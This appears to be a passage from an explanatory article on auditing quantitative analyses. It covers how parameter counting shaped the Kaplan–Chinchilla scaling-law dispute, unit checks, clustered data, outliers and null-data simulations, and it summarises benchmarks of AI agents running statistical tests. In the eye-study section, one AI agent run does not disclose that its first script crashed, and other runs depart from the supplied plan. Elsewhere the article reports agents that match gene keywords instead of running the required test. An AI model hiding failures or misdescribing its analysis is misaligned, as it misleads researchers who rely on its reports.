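A disagreement over counting contributed to a well-known dispute in AI research about scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's loss (its prediction error) falls as developers use more computation, data or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The amount of computation, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a fixed C, developers must therefore choose between a larger model and more data. The best model size grows roughly as Cᵃ, and the dispute was over the value of a.

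*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the compute-optimal number of parameters grows as training compute raised to the power 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, put the exponent at 0.50. For large models, the two results recommend very different parameter and token counts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the Kaplan result as a formula for both counts. At the compute budget used to train the Chinchilla model, that formula gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

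Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. They said they did this because models with different numbers of layers then followed a single trend. The Chinchilla paper counted all parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that this difference, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models, explains most of the gap between the two papers' results.

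Embeddings make up a larger share of small models. If developers double both the width and the number of layers, the layers contain eight times as many parameters but the embeddings only twice as many. Pearce and Song approximate the total as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
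| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |

Kaplan's parameter count, which excludes embeddings, grows 1,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the total count grows only 182-fold. Over this range, this difference alone would raise an exponent of 0.51 to about 0.58.

Leaving out embeddings also changes which model size looks best for a given budget. For the small models at the top of the table, adding 1% to the counted parameters adds only about 0.45% to the total, so enlarging a small model looks like a poor use of computation. For the large models at the bottom, it adds almost 1%. The apparent best size therefore starts lower and climbs faster as the budget grows. When both effects are included, Pearce and Song's equations give an exponent of about 0.71 over this range.

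"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" estimates the exponent that relates the best model size to the compute budget. Simulating the Chinchilla law over Kaplan's full range of model sizes gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published estimates of the law's constants were used. The paper also reports training five tiny models, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters including embeddings. The exponent for these models was 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out.

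Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, offer a rival explanation, in which counting is only one of three causes. They used over 900 training runs at roughly Kaplan's scale, on two datasets. They began by reproducing Kaplan's setup, whose exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size (the amount of data in each training step) brought it to 0.73. Then they changed one thing after another:

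| Setup, with changes added in order | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's count also left out the computation in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually rises, was so long that small models needed extra data to get through it. This made the best model size for small budgets look too small. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, although the Chinchilla paper had blamed the learning-rate schedule.

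Counting the output layer accounts for 38% to 48% of the total fall in the exponent. As with the debt study, that share might change if the corrections were applied in a different order. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on how much each cause contributes, because their experiments used about a thousand times as much computation as Pearce and Song's. Counting was probably a major cause of the discrepancy, but not the only one.

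Later work confirms that the choice of which parameters to count can alone change the exponent substantially. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by including or excluding embeddings. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, fitted the same runs with three different counts. The exponent was 0.75 without the embeddings or output layer, 0.62 with the output layer and 0.56 with both. All three fits had an R² of about 0.996, so an analyst who checked only the quality of the fit would have had no reason to question any of them.

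A similar problem affects the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as computation increases, which Kaplan put at 0.057 and a re-analysis of Chinchilla at 0.178. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla figure applies only to the part of the loss above a floor that no model can get below. For example, suppose the floor is 1.8 and ten times as much computation cuts the total loss from 3.0 to 2.6. The exponent for the total loss is then about 0.06, but the part above the floor falls from 1.2 to 0.8, which gives an exponent of about 0.18.

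### A units table

The first check is to write down the unit and convention of every input, along with the page of the codebook or paper that supports it. For the examples above, the table might look like this:

| Input | Convention | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster impulse | Newton-seconds | Pound-seconds |
| "± 2" after a mean | Standard error, 25 people | Standard deviation |
| Share volatility | Per trading day, 252 a year | Per calendar day |
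| Model size | All parameters | Parameters without embeddings |
| Computation | A multiplication and an addition count as two operations | The pair counts as one |
| Loss | Total | Loss above the floor |

The person or agent filling in the table should work from the data's documentation, not from the code. The table then reveals code that contradicts the documentation, and a blank cell shows that someone has guessed. Blanks are common even in published research. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found 15 that did not describe how they counted parameters or training computation. The table can't reveal an error in the documentation itself, such as a paper that labels its standard errors as standard deviations.

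### Automatic dimensional analysis

Software can then check that the units are consistent. Libraries such as pint for Python can attach a unit to each number. The program then stops if a line of code adds kilograms to seconds, and it can convert pounds of force to newtons. The AI reviewer Skepthical uses pint to check equations (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*).

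But pound-seconds and newton-seconds have the same dimension, force multiplied by time, so the orbiter's file would have passed a check of dimensions alone. A check of units would have helped only if the program that wrote the numbers had also written the correct unit. If the navigation software had labeled the numbers "newton-seconds", as the specification required, the library would have accepted the label.

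Dimensional analysis also misses the other errors described above. A standard error and a standard deviation of squat weights are both in kilograms. A 252-day year and a 365-day year are both measured in days. Parameter counts and exponents have no dimension.

### Comparison with a published value

The next check is to compare the inputs and results with published values. An effect size of d = 14.1 is suspicious, but an error can also produce a believable d of 1.0, so it helps to check the inputs as well. When it isn't clear whether a reported value is a standard error or a standard deviation, *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, suggests comparing it with those of other studies. If similar trials report standard deviations of about 10, a value of 2 is probably a standard error.

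This check misses small errors. Both 15.9% and 19.1% are reasonable volatilities for a share, so the analyst would do better to count the file's rows for one year.

Agreement with a published value can also mislead when both results use the same unsuitable convention. Someone who left embeddings out of the parameter count and got 0.75 could take Kaplan's 0.73 as confirmation. It is safer to convert both results to the same convention before comparing them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) took scaling laws fitted without embeddings and corrected them to total parameters before reusing them.

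### Rescaling an input

The last check is to change an input by a known factor and see whether the output changes as it should. Software testers call this a metamorphic test, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For instance, if an analyst converts weights from kilograms to grams, the standard deviation should become 1,000 times larger and Cohen's d should stay the same. If d changes, the code may still contain a step written for kilograms, such as a rule that drops weights above 300 as typing errors.

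This test can't detect an error that multiplies the result by a constant. Doubling a thruster's impulse doubles the calculated change in velocity, whether the file is in pound-seconds or newton-seconds. Doubling every daily return doubles the annual volatility, whichever number of days the code uses to annualize it.

The test works better when the two possible conventions predict different changes. With the raw data from the trial, for example, the analyst could include every person's record four times. The standard deviation would hardly change, but the standard error would fall by about half. Code that correctly divides by the standard deviation would still give a d of about 0.2, while the result from code that divides by the standard error would rise from 1.0 to about 2.0. The analyst can't do this with only the published summary.

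When testing whether a scaling law depends on how parameters were counted, it matters how the counts are changed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those given by a standard formula for all 50 models, by up to 15.2%. The main results barely changed when they used the formula's counts. They then multiplied all the counts by a constant, which left the exponents almost unchanged, so this test would pass whether or not the counts included embeddings.

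Adding a constant had a much larger effect, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Increasing the constant from about −40 million to +40 million raised the exponent relating loss to model size from 0.20 to 0.48. If the corresponding exponent for data stays at 0.37, the disputed exponent a falls from about 0.65 to 0.43.

A useful test of a scaling law is to refit it under each plausible counting convention, as Saunders and colleagues did. If the exponent changes, the analyst has to choose a convention that suits the intended use. For example, a count used to divide up a computing budget should include the output layer, because that layer uses compute.

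## Checking that the statistical test and the model fit the data

An analysis can get every unit of measurement right and still use a test or model that doesn't fit how the data arose. A reviewer can check for this by asking five questions in order. What did the researchers sample or assign independently? What scale does the outcome have? Do a few points drive the result? Which variables does the model adjust for, and does the treatment affect them? Does the test address the claim?

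### Counting independent observations

A p-value depends on the number of independent observations, which may be far smaller than the number of rows in the data. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) equate the sample size with the number of experimental units, the things researchers independently assign to a condition. If a researcher gives a drug or a placebo to ten pregnant mice and then weighs their 80 pups, the sample size is 10. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 published animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring. Only 22% used the right sample size, 46% counted too many units, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

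Suppose an agent compares two teaching methods using the scores of 1,000 pupils, 50 from each of 20 schools, with ten schools using each method. Pupils at the same school share teachers and neighborhoods, so their scores are correlated, in this example at 0.1.

If the scores were independent with variance σ², the mean of one school's 50 scores would have a variance of σ²/50. But each of the 50 × 49 ordered pairs of pupils adds a covariance of 0.1σ² to the variance of the sum. Dividing by 50² gives the variance of the mean:

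(50σ² + 50 × 49 × 0.1σ²) / 50² = (σ²/50) × (1 + 49 × 0.1) = (σ²/50) × 5.9

The factor of 5.9 is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. The 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 170 independent pupils would.

An ordinary t-test doesn't account for this, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.4. The result is called significant whenever the difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, which equals 0.81 true standard errors. If the teaching methods are equally good, the test will give a significant result about 42% of the time instead of 5%.

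The table shows how the problem changes with the correlation and the group size, again with 20 groups. The correlation of 0.019 comes from a trial of X-ray guidelines in medical practices, an example in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*.

| Group size | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
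| 50 | 0.019 | 1.9 | 518 | 16% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 62% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 50.9 | 196 | 78% |

Collecting ten times as many pupils from the same schools adds little information, but it makes the false-positive rate much worse.

Simulations agree with the formula. In *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, Ntani, Inskip and colleagues (2021) simulated data with 100 groups of 100 observations and a correlation of 0.1. When the explanatory variable differed mostly between groups, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value 44% to 45% of the time, compared with 45% from the formula.

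The same problem arises in research on AI. If someone asks a language model 20 questions 50 times each, the 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent observations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

The simplest remedy for the school study is to average each school's scores and compare the two sets of ten averages. Analysts more often use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between groups but needs a correction when there are few groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that with six groups, uncorrected mixed-effects models had a false-positive rate of over 8%. The rate for generalized estimating equations, another popular method, was 18.5%.

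If half the pupils in every school had used each method, differences between schools would largely cancel out, and a test that ignored the schools could have too large a standard error instead. But if the method works better in some schools than in others, ignoring that variation can raise the false-positive rate to between 20% and 50%, according to *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*. Yet in simulations from *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017), where the effect varied greatly between groups, the ordinary standard errors were accurate and those adjusted for clustering were far too large.

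These results are compatible because they depend on which groups the claim covers. Abadie and colleagues assigned treatment to individuals at random and estimated its average effect in the same 100 groups they sampled. A claim about other schools would also have to allow for chance in which schools took part. The reviewer can't tell from the data which case applies, and needs to know how the researchers chose the schools, how they assigned the treatment, and which population the written claim covers.

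### The scale of the outcome

The next check is whether the model suits the type of outcome, which may be a yes-or-no answer, a count, an ordered rating, an amount or a time until some event. Times are easy to get wrong because a study often ends before the event has happened to everyone. Suppose every light bulb of one brand fails after 20 months and every bulb of another would fail after 30, but the study stops at 24. An agent that treats 24 months as the second brand's lifetime will report a difference of 4 months instead of 10. If it drops the bulbs that still work, it will have no data on the second brand. Survival models, such as Cox regression, use the information that these bulbs lasted at least 24 months.

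Comparing the means of ordered ratings assumes that moving from 1 to 2 matters as much as moving from 4 to 5. A few very large values can dominate the mean of amounts such as income or waiting time. The mean may still be appropriate if the total matters, but not if the question is about a typical person.

### A few points that drive the result

Unusual values affect a regression most when they lie far from the other points. If nine tumors' values on two measures form a square grid, with every combination of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is zero. Adding a tenth tumor at 12 on both measures raises it to 0.94, with a p-value below 0.001. On the same ten tumors, a Spearman test, which replaces each value with its rank, gives a correlation of only 0.29 and a p-value of about 0.4.

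*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from real cancer data. The task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumor is associated with its purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme outliers but still ran a linear regression and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test found no significant association.

A reviewer can check whether a few data points drive the result by plotting the data and refitting the model without the most influential ones. If the conclusion changes, the report should give both results. The outliers may still be accurate. New Zealand's economy really did have a terrible year in 1951, but readers of "Growth in a Time of Debt" needed to know how much the result depended on it.

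### Variables that the treatment changes

A model adjusts for a variable by comparing people who have the same value of it. This helps when the variable comes before the treatment and affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, a model that leaves out severity will make the drug look worse than it is.

Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can remove a real effect. Suppose a course leads people to study two more hours a week, each extra hour adds 3 points to their exam score, and the lessons themselves add 1 point. The course therefore raises scores by 7 points. A model that adjusts for study time compares people who studied equally long, so its estimate will be 1 point. That could be a correct estimate of the course's benefit apart from extra study, but only if nothing else affects both study time and scores.

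Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, found a related error when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a published analysis. The analysis covered 7,802 eyes treated with repeated injections for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In the original results, reading five more letters on an eye chart at the start was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision (a hazard ratio of 1.434).

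The number of injections grows during follow-up and partly reflects how the eye is doing. The plan that Wu and colleagues gave the agent therefore excluded it from the model and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. In four of them, the hazard ratio fell from 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26. It stayed near 1.43 in the other four, so including the variable can't fully explain the drop, and how each run coded it probably mattered too.

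Because the code contradicted the plan, this was an implementation error, and a reviewer could have found it by comparing the two.

### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Sometimes each test in an analysis is correct, but none tests the claim. Suppose a drug improves a score by 6 points in men and 3 points in women, each with a standard error of 2.5. The p-values are 0.016 and 0.23, so the agent reports that the drug works better in men. But the difference between the effects is 3 points with a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5, which gives a p-value of 0.40.

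Inferring that a drug works better in one group because its effect is significant only there can easily produce false findings. If the drug works equally well in both groups and each group's test has a 50% chance of reaching significance, exactly one test will be significant half the time. With an 80% chance for each, this will still happen 32% of the time. A direct test of the difference at the 5% significance level would find a false difference only 5% of the time.

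Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles from five leading journals for the error of concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. In 157 of the articles, the researchers had compared two effects in a way that might lead to this error. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 made the error at least once. In another 120 articles, on cellular and molecular neuroscience, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found at least 25 with the error and none with the correct test.

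Not all of the 79 articles reached wrong conclusions. In about a third, the difference between the effects was probably significant anyway, and in others the main conclusion may not have depended on it. The fix is usually to test an interaction, a term in the model for how much the effect differs between groups. The reviewer should look for that term whenever a report contains words like "only in", "more than" or "specific to".

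The analysis also has to correct for the number of tests. An agent that tests 20,000 genes at the 5% level will call about 1,000 significant even if none of them differs between the groups. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, found that AI agents repeatedly used uncorrected p-values and so reported several times too many genes. In other cases, agents selected genes by matching keywords in gene names or descriptions instead of running the required test.

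### How often AI agents get the right p-value

Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks, to measure how reliably agents choose and run a statistical test. Each task provides a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but doesn't name a method. The agent writes R code and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis.

The answer keys come from published analyses. For economics, Miao and colleagues ran the papers' own code. For biology, they rewrote each analysis from the paper's methods section, and for medicine they used analyses from a university's biostatistics teaching materials. They took every p-value from the record of an actual run, discarded results they couldn't reproduce, and had reviewers trained in statistics check each task. They also planted problems in the data, including outliers, unequal variances and clustered observations.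 The 222 hard tasks either contain such problems or need a method that requires careful modeling, such as Cox regression, and the other 203 are easy.

The table gives the average percentage of single attempts that succeeded. An attempt passes the stricter standard if its decision is right and its p-value is close to the key's. Miao and colleagues convert each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard errors from zero that would produce it, and require the two z-scores to differ by less than 0.5. For example, if the key's p-value is 0.04, any p-value from about 0.011 up to 0.05 passes.

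| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
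| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

A coin flip would get half the decisions right, so 58% on the hard tasks is a poor result. Some models score below 50% because an attempt with no readable answer counts as wrong. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. In the experiments on target quantities, newer models did much better than older ones, so these scores may understate what the best agents can do.

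### Training on checked p-values

Miao and colleagues trained the two Qwen-2.5-Coder models to do better on such tasks, and called the resulting pair Fisher-R1. The training used worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and then reinforcement learning. For each training task, a program simulated a dataset and ran the designated method on it to produce the answer key.

The reward doesn't depend directly on the method. It is zero if the attempt lacks reasoning, code or a readable answer. Otherwise, 10% of it depends on the decision and 90% on the p-value:

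reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z − z\*|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0)

Here z is the agent's p-value converted to a z-score, z\* is the key's, and both are capped at 5.

In one training task, an agent must determine whether response times differ between two groups of web servers. The times are heavily skewed, and the designated method is the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. It gives a p-value of 0.018, or a z-score of 2.36. Welch's t-test, which compares means, gives a p-value of 0.071, or a z-score of 1.80. The agent scores 1.00 if it runs the Mann–Whitney test, but only 0.9 × exp(−0.55), or about 0.52, if it runs Welch's test, with no credit for the decision.

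Training compares eight attempts at each task. If four attempts use each test, the average reward is 0.76, so the update favors the Mann–Whitney test. Unlike a reward for passing unit tests, this reward can differ between correctly coded methods, but only when their p-values differ. On well-behaved data, the two tests often give nearly the same p-value.

Most of the improvement came from the trained model finishing more tasks. In one run of each 7B model over all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing the method fell from 50 to 29. But the original model had fewer chances to choose a wrong method, because it often failed before producing a usable analysis. Among tasks without an operational failure, method errors fell from about 21% to 7%, assuming the categories don't overlap. This suggests training also improved the choice of method.

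### Whether a single answer key is fair

P-Bench may count some defensible analyses as errors, because linear and rank-based tests measure different things. Suppose every request to server A takes 100 milliseconds. On server B, 90% of requests take 90 milliseconds and the rest take 250, for an average of 106. With enough data, a rank-based test will show that B is faster, and a comparison of means will show that A is. A company that pays for total computing time should compare means, while one that cares about the typical user may prefer ranks. The question "does response time differ?" is too vague to determine which test is right.

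Miao and colleagues recognize that several methods may be defensible, and say this is why they don't reward the choice of method directly. This only partly answers the objection, because their own example treats Welch's test as naive and gives its p-value about half the reward.

Doubling the allowed difference in z-scores to 1 raised GPT-5.4's score on the hard tasks only from 30.5% to 38.4%, so most of its failures were not near misses. The researchers attributed 78 of the 213 failures in the Fisher-R1-7B run to the choice or design of the statistical model. If all 78 analyses were defensible, the success rate would rise from 50% to 68%.

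Another 65 failures involved planted problems or data quality, where reasonable analysts can also disagree. In one medical task, the reference analysis used 5,732 of 9,105 patients after filtering and handling missing data. An analyst who filled in the missing values could reasonably get a different p-value. The stricter score therefore measures agreement with the published analysis and probably understates how many analyses are defensible.

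The agent in the tumor example failed mainly because it saw that a few points could be driving its result and didn't check. Miao and colleagues call GPT-5.4's result a false discovery, but that criticism is weaker because a non-significant Spearman test doesn't prove that there is no association.

### Knowing about a check and running it

Other studies also suggest that agents often know the right statistical ideas but fail to apply them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that language models answering introductory statistics questions differed more in how reliably they applied concepts than in which concepts they mentioned. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), which used problems from mathematical modeling contests, unrealistic assumptions accounted for under 6% of the models' failures with assumptions. More often, models stated a testable assumption but didn't test it. In one task in *DARE* (2026),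 all ten language models had the documentation for the correct R function but still set up a different statistical model from the one the task required.

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 404 questions on 18 statistical topics. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%. Every model did worse at analyzing data with a set of statistical functions than at answering questions about statistics.

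Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to statistical ability. They examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and another model got right, and classed 74% of the errors as statistical, such as looking for outliers when the question called for a comparison of variances. But the software around the model also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% on the practical questions with a basic setup and 85% with a framework called CrewAI. So a model that produces a wrong analysis may still be able to do the right one.

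### A clinical analysis, stage by stage

The eye study by Wu and colleagues shows where such failures occur in a longer analysis. They ran Claude in three modes: a chat, a coding tool and a more independent agent. In each mode, they asked it to propose research questions, write and carry out its own plan, or carry out a detailed plan they supplied. They ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total.

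| Stage | What the agent did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | Importance averaged 4.2 out of 5 | Novelty averaged 3.0, and some questions needed missing data |
| Writing a plan | All nine plans chose suitable survival methods | Several were vague about injections or the scale for eyesight |
| Selecting eyes | Seven of eight completed runs with the supplied plan matched the original 5,978 | Seven of nine runs with their own plan left out 184 eyes |
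| Estimating survival curves | Median times were almost identical in all 17 completed runs | No important errors |
| Fitting the Cox model | Several hazard ratios matched the original | Many runs included the injection count; one run split the data into far too many rows |
| Checking assumptions | One run mentioned a key assumption | No run tested it |
| Reporting numbers | Nearly all the text matched the output | One run didn't disclose that its first script had crashed |
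| Interpreting results | 8 of 17 summaries were fully satisfactory | Two contained clinically important errors |

Two of the best plans led to some of the worst results, and in one case the code added the injection count that the plan had ruled out. Repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed every error. In the chat and coding modes, all six runs with their own plan left out the same 184 eyes, because the code excluded values equal to a cutoff when it should have included them.

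Some errors made the results look better. One run had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised its concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks eyes by risk, from 0.749 to 0.867. In the same run, eyes with better sight at the start appeared to keep good vision for less time. The AI called this paradoxical instead of checking the code. An eye doctor would probably have questioned it immediately.

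The original analysis code treated eyes as independent, even though two can belong to one patient. The agent's models did the same, so comparing the agent's results with the published ones could not have revealed the mistake. The harm was probably limited because a patient has at most two eyes, which means the design effect can't exceed 2 in a simple comparison between patients.

Several variables also violated the proportional hazards assumption, which is that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. If a treatment doubles the rate of recovery in the first year and makes no difference afterwards, the fitted model will have a single hazard ratio between 1 and 2, and its value will depend on how long the study lasted.

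When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostics explicitly, the agent ran them successfully in 17 of 18 runs. The plan should therefore list each check, require its output, and include a fallback if the check fails, such as letting the hazard ratio change over time.

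## Running the whole analysis on data with a known answer

Diagnostics such as a test of proportional hazards each check one assumption. A reviewer can also run the complete analysis on data with a known answer. This turns a methodological requirement into a test that a computer can run. For example, "allow for the fact that pupils at the same school resemble each other" is too vague to execute, but it has a measurable consequence. If two teaching methods are equally good, the analysis should report a difference between them in about 5% of studies. A program can generate 1,000 such studies and count how many times the analysis reports a difference.

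### Counting false positives on null data

Null data are data in which the effect under study is absent. For the school study, with 20 schools, 50 pupils in each and a correlation of 0.1 between pupils at the same school, the test could look like this in Python:

```python
false_positives = 0
for run in range(1000):
    school = rng.normal(0, 0.1 ** 0.5, size=(20, 1))  # shared by a whole school
    pupil = rng.normal(0, 0.9 ** 0.5, size=(20, 50))
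    scores = school + pupil
    if analyze(scores[:10], scores[10:]) < 0.05:      # returns a p-value
        false_positives += 1
assert 37 <= false_positives <= 63
```

If `analyze` compares the pupils with an ordinary t-test, the count will be around 420, as the formula for the design effect predicts. If it compares school averages, the count will be around 50.

The count varies by chance. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. The measured rate will therefore be within about 1.4 points of the true one 95% of the time, which gives the limits of 37 and 63. With 100 runs the margin is 4.3 points, which is too wide to tell 5% from 8%, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. A sound analysis will fall outside these limits about one time in 20, so if a count is just outside them, the reviewer should repeat the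 test with more runs before looking for a fault.

The `analyze` function has to contain every step that depends on the data, including the removal of outliers and the choice of model. Otherwise the count will cover only the final test. The count can also show that a correction removes only some of the false positives. *Functional neuroimaging effects of recently discovered genetic risk loci for schizophrenia* describes a simulation by Sullivan of 1,000 genetic datasets with no true associations. Without correction for multiple tests, 96.8% of the datasets gave at least one significant result. Correcting for the number of genetic variants reduced this to 31.4%, and only a correction for all the independent tests brought it down to 5%.

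### Planting an effect and checking the intervals

An analysis that never finds anything will produce no false positives. The unpaired test in the exam example has such an inflated standard error that it would give practically no significant results in 1,000 runs on null data. A reviewer who checked only for too many false positives would let it pass.

The next step is therefore to plant an effect of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. With a planted improvement of 2 points, the paired test would detect the change in almost every run and the unpaired test in almost none.

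Planted effects also reveal bias that doesn't show up in null data. In the earlier example of a course that raises scores by 7 points, 6 of them through extra study, a model that adjusts for study time estimates an effect of 1 point. If the simulated course changes neither study time nor scores, the same model will correctly estimate zero.

The reviewer can use the same runs to check how often the 95% confidence intervals contain the planted value. They should contain it in about 95% of runs, again within 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 runs. This check shows whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide, even when the estimates are correct on average.

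| Faulty analysis | False positives on null data | Average estimate of a planted effect | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test on the same people | About 0% | Correct | About 100% |
| Ordinary t-test that ignores schools | 42% | Correct | 58% |
| Adjusting for study time | 5% | 1 point instead of 7 | Near 0% in a large study |

### Shuffling labels and trying impossible effects

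Simulated data contain only what their author put in, so they may lack the odd distributions, missing values and typing errors found in real data. A reviewer can keep these features but remove the effect by taking the real data and shuffling the labels that show who received the treatment. The reviewer then reruns the analysis, and repeats both steps many times.

The reviewer has to shuffle the labels in the same way the study assigned the treatment. In the school study, all the pupils at a school should receive the same new label. If the reviewer shuffles the labels of individual pupils instead, each group will contain pupils from every school, and the ordinary t-test will look sound because it will give about 5% false positives.

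Comparing the real result with the shuffled ones also gives a p-value directly. This is called a permutation test, and it needs enough units to shuffle. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 schools into two groups of ten, but only 20 ways to divide six schools into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with six schools is 0.1.

To check whether the groups differed from the start, the reviewer can run the analysis on a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. If people who took a course this year appear to gain 5 points from it on last year's exam, they were probably stronger students already. Shuffling can't reveal this difference, because it breaks the link between the treatment and everything else. Finding no effect on last year's exam is weaker evidence, because people who became more motivated only this year would have had ordinary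 scores last year, and the comparison would still be biased.

### Brain scans without a task

The best-known check of this kind tested for the effect of a treatment that never took place. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Researchers test each voxel for activity that changes with a task. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number of voxels in a typical scan at roughly 50,000, so about 2,500 would pass a 5% test by chance.

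Most researchers deal with this by looking for clusters of neighboring voxels. They first keep the voxels whose p-values are below a cutoff, often 0.01 or 0.001. Software then calculates how large a cluster must be for chance to produce one at least that large anywhere in the brain in only 5% of studies.

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested whether the false positive rate was really 5%. They analyzed resting scans of 499 healthy people as if the people had been doing a task, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest. Some analyses looked for brain activity that matched the imaginary task in a single group. Others divided people at random into two groups and looked for a difference between them. Any significant cluster was a false positive.

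Eklund and colleagues combined scans from three sites, four imaginary tasks, four amounts of smoothing (blurring that reduces noise), two sample sizes and the two kinds of comparison into 192 settings. For each setting, they ran 1,000 random analyses with each of five tools from the packages SPM, FSL and AFNI, using three kinds of threshold, for a total of 2.88 million analyses. They also tried a permutation test.

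The single figures in the table come from *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the study. The ranges come from *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017), where Cox, Chen and colleagues took them from the published results. Parametric methods calculate the threshold from a mathematical model of the noise.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
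|---|---|
| Parametric, clusters, cutoff 0.01 | Mostly 15–40%, at worst 70% |
| Parametric, clusters, cutoff 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| FSL's FLAME1 tool, clusters | Often below 5% |
| Rule of thumb: cutoff 0.001 and at least 80 mm³ | 50–90% with most tools |
| Parametric, single voxels | 5% or less |
| Permutation, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation, one group | Sometimes too high, at worst 40% |

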